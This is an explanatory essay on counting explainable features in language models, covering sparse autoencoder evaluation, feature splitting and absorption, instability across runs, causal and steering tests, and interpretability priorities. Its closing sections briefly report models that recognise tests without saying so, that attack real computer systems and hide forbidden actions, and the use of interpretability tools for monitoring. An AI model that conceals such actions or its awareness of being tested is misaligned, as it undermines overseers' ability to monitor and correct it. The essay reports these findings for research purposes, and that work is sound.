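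These two signs can conflict. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes two latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one firing on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Yet their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations made the same test word more likely. We would count them as two features based on when they fire, but as closer to one based on what they add to the model's activations. Among pairs with similar directions, 21.5% fired in largely separate places.

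### Moving the pass mark

The 80% in the example depends on the score that counts as a pass. The table extends the example with invented results for three pass marks.

| Pass mark | Passed, of 200 | Estimated number | Share of control that passes | Lead over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 160 | 56,000 | 60% | 14,000 |
| 0.8 | 110 | 38,500 | 25% | 21,000 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 17,500 | 5% | 14,000 |

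Raising the pass mark cuts the estimated number of explainable features by more than two thirds, although the network and the dictionary stay the same. As the mark rises, the lead over the control grows and then shrinks. A researcher who picks the mark after seeing the scores can therefore get almost any headline result, so it is better to fix the mark in advance or publish the whole distribution of scores.

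The number of latents that count as explainable depends heavily on the pass mark. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used detection to score explanations for SAEs with 32,768 latents. A quarter of the explanations scored below 0.62 and a quarter scored above 0.8. An SAE of this size therefore has about 24,600 explainable latents if the pass mark is 0.62, but about 8,200 if it is 0.8.

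The problem remains when human judgement replaces the score. The three experts in the study by Kim and colleagues got totals between 7,319 and 8,403 for the same dictionary. They differed mainly in how readily they called a latent noisy.

Whether researchers report the number of explainable features or their share can also change which dictionary looks best. *Beyond Top Words* (2026), which uses SAEs to find topics in collections of documents, reports that allowing more active latents per document generally raised the number of latents that passed a lenient test. But a larger share passed when only four or eight were active per document.

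### One concept, many latents

In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. All three are explainable, so the count of explainable features goes up by two. The split tells us something about how base64 text varies without revealing two new subjects that the model represents.

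In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured splitting with a task that is easy to check, naming the first letter of a word. They trained a simple classifier on the single latent that best identified a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, "starts with L" had split into one latent for capital L and another for lowercase l. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because both latents are easy to identify.

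Some splits make less sense. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes SAEs that divided an attribute with only two possible values among ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small, mostly separate group of examples, and the groups had no clear meaning.

The training loss can reward this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a toy case in which 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieve a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two. According to *Towards Principled Evaluations*, such constructions exist however strong the sparsity penalty is, even with unlimited training data.

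A larger dictionary can also raise the count by giving combinations of features their own latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe every coloured shape with six latents, one for each colour and shape, with two active at a time. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time, which the sparsity penalty favours. With ten colours and ten shapes, the count would rise from 20 to 100 without any new information.

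### Latents with hidden exceptions

Absorption also makes a count unreliable, because a latent can look explainable but fail to fire in cases that its explanation covers. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It didn't fire on the word "short", but a different latent that responds to variants of "short" did.

The researchers trained a linear probe to find the model's "starts with S" direction. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Switching off the "short" latent had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but little effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction.

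The sparsity penalty encourages this, and a toy example shows by how much. Suppose a general feature is active on 25% of inputs, and a specific one is active on 5% of inputs, always together with the general one. Let $\delta$ be how much of the general feature the specific latent has taken over, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The survey's formula for the average sparsity penalty then gives

$$0.05\,(2-\delta) + 0.20$$

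which falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption, while the reconstruction stays perfect. If the penalty also counts the length of each direction, full absorption gives 0.27, which is still an improvement. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on data like this and got absorption. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them correctly.

Researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. The survey reports average rates of up to about 0.35, which means that another latent replaced the main one in up to about a third of the cases the probe identified correctly. The true rates may be higher, since the measure excludes cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents replace it together. Detection tests can easily miss these exceptions, as they do other rare false alarms.

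Matryoshka training is one attempt to fix this. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) instead proposes a penalty, calculated across many examples, that encourages an SAE to keep related activations in a single latent. The mathematical condition under which the penalty should work held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorbed pairs. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people find the resulting latents easier to explain.

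### Different runs, different latents

Paulo and Belrose tested how much an SAE's latents depend on its random starting weights. They trained nine SAEs on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They counted two latents as the same if their encoder weights and their decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two of the runs shared only 42% of their latents, and about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, two runs with 131,072 latents each shared 30%.

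Shared latents had better explanations on average, but many unshared ones were explainable too. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its closest match in another run fired on fragments of words and scored 0.56.

A single run misses some explainable features, and adding runs keeps raising the count. For example, if two runs each produce 56,000 explainable latents and share 42% of them, the two runs together contain about 88,000 distinct explainable latents.

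In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75%. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. This is more overlap than Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule compared only decoder directions.

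The unstable latents mattered less to the model. They fired less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable ones still did much more damage to both reconstruction and prediction. Explanations of unstable latents also mentioned a substring more often, 39% of the time compared with 11% for stable ones.

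However, the unstable latents from one run together covered nearly the same region of activation space as those from another, so they weren't simply noise. Similarly, two maps can cover the same field, one with axes pointing north and east and the other with axes pointing north-east and south-east, without sharing an axis. In such a region, the number of dimensions may be a property of the network even when the individual latents are not.

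Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by pooling latents from several runs, removing duplicates, and using the most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE of the usual size. After brief training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Counting only latents that reappear across runs also helps distinguish trained models from random ones. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few latents were stable, although the latents' explanations could still score well.

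A count of latents that both pass a test and reappear across runs is therefore more informative than a count from one run. But SAEs with more stable latents can be worse at reconstruction. When an ordinary ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE had similar numbers of active latents, 81% of the ReLU SAE's latents were stable, compared with 52% of the TopK SAE's, but the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (0.83 against 0.89).

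### Is there one correct list?

If larger dictionaries eventually converged on one list of basic features, researchers could count those features. Leask and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-2 with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, looking for a list that was unique, complete and made of features that can't be divided further.

The small dictionaries were incomplete. In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 latents, including one for "make sure", had no close counterpart in the dictionary with 768. Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction.

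A different problem with the large dictionaries was that many of their latents could be broken into parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second SAE approximated each direction as a sum of about four entries from a list of 2,304. The parts of the Albert Einstein latent included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may well contain information that its parts miss.

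In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list. They prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries should recover more of the list, starting with the most common features, and keep the features that smaller dictionaries found. One condition is that researchers choose the right number of active latents.

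The researchers compared dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger one. One general feature partly disappeared and then came back as the dictionaries grew. With 512 latents, one latent covered words starting with "a". With 2,048, there were separate latents for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", and the general latent fired on only 24% of the "ab" words. With 131,072, the specific latents remained, but the general one fired on 95% of the "ab" words. The temporary loss no longer occurred when the researchers let more latents be active in the smaller dictionaries, which suggests that too much sparsity had caused it.

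This is good evidence against the view that larger dictionaries only break features into smaller pieces, but weaker evidence for a complete list. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, or 2% of the largest dictionary, and we can't tell from this test whether the other 98% are basic units. Peng and colleagues used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and say residual streams still need testing. For now, neither the size of a dictionary nor the number of its latents that pass a test can be treated as the number of features in a language model.

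### What to maximise

"More explainable features" could mean an increase in any of four quantities, and each can increase without anyone understanding the network better.

| Quantity | Easy way to raise it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number that pass | Train a larger dictionary or pool several runs | Splits and near-duplicates count as discoveries |
| Share that pass | Leave out latents that are hard to explain | Nobody explains what those latents did |
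| Distinct concepts | Use a longer list of narrower concepts | "Dog" becomes a hundred breeds |
| Coverage | Compare with a badly damaged model, or allow very long explanations | Poor explanations look good, or nobody can read them |

The number of latents that pass is the easiest measure to inflate, because a larger dictionary can have many more latents without reconstructing the model's activations much better. In experiments by Leask and colleagues, the largest dictionary had 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but the share of GPT-2's performance lost by using the reconstruction fell only from 8.5% to 2%. The share of latents that pass doesn't rise just because a dictionary is larger, but it can be high even when the dictionary captures very little. A dictionary with a single latent for the word "the" could score 100%.

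Counting distinct concepts, as the unique detectors measure does, at least avoids counting duplicates. It works best with a fixed list of concepts that matter for some purpose. For example, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary for Claude, and rarer concepts generally needed larger dictionaries. But a missing latent doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, because several related latents may represent it together.

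Coverage is how much of the network's activity or performance the explained features account for. The simplest version weights each latent by its share of the total activation. These shares are very uneven: Zhang and Wang found that the ten most frequently firing latents typically supply 7.8% of the activation on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs. They also had a judge use explanations to rank three passages by how strongly they activated a latent. The judge got the order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest shares and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. The gap is small and doesn't appear in every SAE design, but it means that an unweighted count can overstate how explainable a dictionary is.

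A better version measures performance. As in the tests by Gao and colleagues and by Tigges and colleagues, the model runs on activations predicted from the explanations:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{L_{\text{average}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{average}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $L_{\text{explained}}$ is its loss with the predicted activations, and $L_{\text{average}}$ is its loss when every latent is fixed at its average. If these losses are 3, 4.5 and 6, the coverage is 50%.

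This version of the score is the hardest to inflate. Duplicating a latent doesn't raise it, leaving out a hard-to-explain latent lowers it, and splitting a latent raises it only if the narrower explanations predict the model's activity better. A network with random weights has no performance to recover, so readable latents in it don't raise the score.

Researchers can still inflate their results by choosing an easy comparison. The smallest dictionary that Leask and colleagues tested recovered 91.5% of GPT-2's performance when compared with setting activations to zero, but 87.6% when compared with replacing them with their average. Researchers can also inflate results by using very long explanations or a huge number of short ones. The best defence is to limit the length of each explanation and report coverage for the best 100, 1,000 and 10,000 explanations, on text not used to write them.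 Rare behaviour needs a separate test, because it barely affects an average over ordinary text.

By this standard, 10,000 short explanations that restore 60% of a model's performance are better than 56,000 that restore 40%. A judge has to predict the activations of every latent, which takes far more computation than scoring a sample of 200. This is partly why researchers usually report the share of latents that pass instead.

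## Whether explainable features account for what the network does

An explanation such as "French text" may predict perfectly when a feature fires, even if the feature has no effect on later layers or has an effect unrelated to French. To find out what a feature does, researchers have to change it and see how the output changes.

### Changing a feature on purpose

Suppose a latent's explanation is "French text". Researchers can test its role in several ways:

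- **Switch it off.** They set its activation to zero, or to its average. The model should get worse at predicting French but not English.
- **Turn it up.** They raise its activation while the model answers an English prompt. The model should drift into French.
- **Swap it.** They give it the activation it had on a different text. The output should change to match that text.
- **Simulate it.** They replace its activations with those a judge predicts from the explanation. The model should work about as well as before.

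Tests that change a feature and observe the effect can mislead. Switching off a feature may do little because other parts of the network do the same job. For example, the CoinRun network still avoided many buzzsaws after researchers disabled its buzzsaw feature. Turning a feature far above its normal range shows what effects its direction can have, which may differ from its effects in ordinary use. Successful results also need to be compared with a control, since partly random dictionaries did about as well as trained ones on a causal editing test.

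### High scores without the expected effect

Huang and colleagues ran the swapping test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They first sampled 300 of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. On new sentences, these explanations had an average precision of only 0.64 and a recall of 0.50.

The causal test uses tasks that depend on the concept in the explanation. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, the researchers record its activation on "The year after 2000 is", then run the model on "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. Other tasks involve converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capitals.

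Because a concept may be spread over many neurons, the researchers swapped whole groups. They compared neurons chosen by their explanations with the same number of random neurons, and with neurons whose activations best tracked the concept. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as the random ones. They did better only for numbers, and even there they did far worse than the neurons chosen by activation.

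The comparison with random neurons makes this result serious. The researchers found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer, but that may be because hundreds of neurons do the same job. Even so, a useful set of explanations should help researchers choose better groups of neurons than random selection does. The activation method had some advantage because it used the test inputs to choose its neurons. The models are also old, so the result is more a warning about the method than an estimate of how well current explanations work.

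### Describing what a feature writes

If an explanation covers only when a feature fires, it is not surprising that it fails to predict the feature's effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, therefore tried two ways of describing the effects. The first takes the feature's direction $v$ and calculates

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

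where $W_U$ is the table that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token, and LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step. The highest numbers in $w$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes. The second method turns the feature up on 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, a language model turns the list of tokens into a description.

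Researchers tested whether a description matched a feature's effect on the output by amplifying the feature while the model generated text, then doing the same with two random features. A judge picked which of the three sets of texts fitted the description, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. For SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with descriptions based on examples where the feature fires, and 56.5% and 54.9% of the time with descriptions from two output-based methods. The output-based descriptions did worse on a test of whether they described what makes a feature fire. Combining all three kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

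Even the combined descriptions reached only about 66% on residual-stream latents. Assuming the judge guesses whenever it doesn't recognise the right texts, it recognised them for about half of the latents. With the ordinary descriptions, which reached 49.2%, it did so for about a quarter.

One feature fired mainly on sentences about business competition and promoted the idea of war. Together, these descriptions suggest "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 latents, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 latents. For 23 they described different parts of one idea, for another 23 the output-based description was more general, and for 13 they had no clear connection.

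Using prompts based on the output-based descriptions, the researchers activated some latents that had seemed dead: 62% of the residual-stream latents they tried and 9.1% of the MLP ones. However, they tried about 1,600 prompts per latent, and most successes came from a start-of-text marker followed by a single token, so the result shows that these latents can fire but not that they do anything in normal text.

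### Why firing patterns can't settle the question

Suppose two latents always fire together with equal strength, but the model's answer depends only on the first. Both latents will correlate equally with the answer, however much text researchers collect. Researchers can tell them apart by switching them off one at a time, since only switching off the first affects the answer.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this point. If a change moves the activations in a direction in which ordinary prompts never move them, data from those prompts can't determine even whether the effect is positive or negative. They recommend using the gradient, which gives the model's sensitivity to small changes:

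$$\text{predicted change in output} \approx \Delta \cdot \nabla F$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change to the activations and $\nabla F$ is the gradient of the output. If a latent has an activation of 3, and each unit along its direction raises the output by 0.1, switching the latent off should lower the output by about 0.3.

Across four pairs of models and SAEs, this calculation correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases where switching off a latent had any effect. A regression on the latent's activations was right in only 17–35% of these cases. This is worse than guessing the direction at random, probably in part because the regression used only the last token and so predicted no change for latents that fire only on earlier tokens.

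In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method ranked one latent as the most important, but switching it off barely changed the probability. Switching off the 23rd-ranked latent raised the probability to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration. The gradient helps researchers choose which latents to change, but someone still has to work out what those latents mean.

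Causal tests sometimes support an explanation strongly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes 129 two-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When each question came with a statement that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The researchers traced this drop to a "refusal" feature that stopped the model from attending to the correct answer. Turning down the feature raised accuracy to 93%. They present the result as preliminary, but the effect has the size and direction that the explanation predicts.

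### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction would miss some of the network's activity even if every latent had a perfect explanation. *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* divides this missing part into features that the dictionary is too small to include, errors that a linear formula can predict from the activations, and errors that it can't. For one layer of a 9-billion-weight Gemma model, the fitted trend levels off at about 19% of the variance unexplained as the dictionary grows. Adding the predictable errors back would still leave about 12% unexplained.

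To show how much the missing part matters, researchers often report the share of performance recovered when the model runs on the reconstruction:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

The three losses are measured with the model's activations set to zero, replaced with the SAE's reconstruction, and left unchanged. As with the GPT-4 dictionary, even a poor reconstruction can score high, because setting the residual stream to zero makes the loss very high.

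The score is also linear in loss, although later improvements in loss take far more computation than early ones. Bushnaq points out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is therefore much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, and suggests measuring instead how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the SAE.

An invented example shows how the conversion works. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 12 when its activations are zero, and that models of its kind follow the formula

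$$L = 1.5 + 0.5\,c^{-0.15}$$

where $c$ is training compute as a fraction of what this model used. Solving for $c$ gives the last column.

| Loss with the SAE | Performance recovered | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 99.5% | 53% |
| 2.2 | 98% | 11% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.07% |

The middle row resembles the real result for the GPT-4 dictionary, 98.2% and 10%. Bushnaq knew of no better converted result and guessed that most SAEs would get between 1% and 10%. By the invented formula, even the 2.9% rise in loss from removing weak neuron activations would be like losing about half of the training compute.

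Nobody seems to have published conversions for the newer Gemma and Qwen dictionaries, so it is hard to say how much the situation has improved since 2024. These figures also cover only one SAE at one layer. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several SAEs, whose errors may add up. Training the language model a little more with the SAE in place can reduce the loss, but the latents then describe a slightly different model.

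The conversion requires a reliable scaling formula, which researchers rarely have for other people's models. A few common features may account for much of the loss, so a figure of 10% doesn't mean that the latents capture 10% of the model's features. An incomplete dictionary can still be useful if it contains the features that matter for a particular task.

### Detecting known concepts

That makes practical tasks a good test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations for 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. The SAE classifiers used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers. The other classifiers used the raw activations and ranged from logistic regression to small neural networks.

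With so many methods, an SAE would do best on some datasets by luck. To avoid this problem, for each dataset the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data, then measured its results on separate test data. They did this with and without SAEs among the methods. SAEs did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test result.

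On average, SAEs gave no improvement when good data was scarce, whether there were as few as two training examples, the groups were very unequal, or up to half the labels were wrong. They might have been expected to help more in these conditions, because a few meaningful latents should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw numbers. SAEs also tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language.

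The latents' explanations helped to show what went wrong. One classifier was meant to recognise the phrase "living room", but one of its eight latents responded to objects in scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent for living rooms improved the results on the changed texts. But an SAE computes its latents from the raw activations, so it can't add information that is unavailable to a classifier trained directly on those activations, and it may lose some.

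### Steering towards known concepts

A classifier shows that a network contains certain information, and steering tests whether researchers can use that information to control the output. *AxBench* (2025) compares methods of getting a language model to include a given concept in its answers. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, which many people took as a serious setback for SAEs.

The choice of latents may have been partly to blame. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled latents with a supervised method. SAEs then came close to AxBench's reference result for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of extra weights. Latents chosen using only the interpretability parts of the method also had effects that matched their labels surprisingly well. So SAE directions can be good for steering even if the usual labels are a bad guide to them. However,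 supervision requires labelled examples, and not needing them is one of the main attractions of SAEs.

### The coffee latent that fires on coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, show that a feature's effects can differ from what its label suggests. They used a public collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers.

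One latent, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", behaved as its label suggests. It fired on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Increasing its activation made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

Another latent, in a later layer, had the label "references to coffee" but fired on the token "coff", including in "coffin". The researchers gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally wrote about a coffin, but when the researchers reduced this latent's activation, it wrote "casket" instead.

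Here the latent's firing and its effect match, and only the label is wrong. "The token *coff*" would be a short and accurate explanation. Ronge and colleagues still count the case against SAEs, because the goal was to find human concepts rather than strings of letters. The wrong label is also a practical danger, because someone who turned down this latent to stop the model from discussing coffins would remove the word, but the model could still discuss the idea.

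The researchers found more than 150 latents across the model with "coffee" in their labels. Five were in the same layer, with labels such as "cafés and coffee culture" and "coffee and its cultural significance". For each of these five labels, they chose ten phrases that should suit it best. The matching latent was the one that responded most strongly for only two of the five groups of phrases. Such labels suggest distinctions that the latents may not make, so a list of labels can seem to give more detail about the model than it does.

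Steering could also be erratic. When the researchers turned up a tennis latent slightly, the model's stated favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer. Turning it up further produced tennis, followed by several other sports.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and didn't estimate how common these failures are. But several of the bad labels would have been easy to catch. For example, one latent labelled as being about climate change fired on almost 97% of tokens.

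### Finding things nobody was looking for

The probing and steering tests favour direct methods because each test starts with a concept that someone has already named. Supporters of explainable features can reply that the features are most valuable for discovery, since researchers can't train a classifier for a problem they haven't thought of.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested part of this reply. They used latents to look for wrong labels and misleading patterns in their datasets, and found some. Simple methods without SAEs gave similar results, so even an impressive discovery made with a dictionary does not by itself show that the dictionary was necessary.

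Evidence from 2026 is more encouraging, although much of it comes from other tools. Shone and Dunlap compared ordinary neurons in models before and after extra training to look for the ones behind hidden behaviours. They also studied models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how. An ordinary test of the model's answers could easily have missed this.

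Another tool describes whole activation vectors without dividing them into a fixed list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second is trained to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. AI agents with this tool also outperformed the baselines on an automated benchmark for investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

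These results are evidence that looking inside a network can reveal things people didn't know to look for. They are weaker evidence for SAE dictionaries, because the discoveries came from ordinary neurons and from translating activations into text.

Written descriptions need causal tests as much as labels do. Training rewards the two copies for rebuilding the activations, but doesn't directly reward faithful or understandable descriptions. In principle, the copies could develop a private code that reads like normal English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. Researchers could also edit one claim in a description, rebuild the activations from the edited text, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

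### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

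Part of the reason is urgency. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their output may reveal less about what they are doing. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. The other part is that, according to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

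A team could explain most of a model's features and still be unable to work out how they combine to produce an answer, so the decision doesn't show that networks have few explainable features or that existing counts are too high. It also doesn't settle the dispute over ordinary neurons, which researchers can study without a complete account of the network.

It does suggest that the number of explained features is a poor guide to how useful interpretability is for safety. A tool that translates activations has no fixed list of features to count. Progress on such a tool depends on whether its descriptions are true and reveal something investigators couldn't have learned more easily from the model's output.
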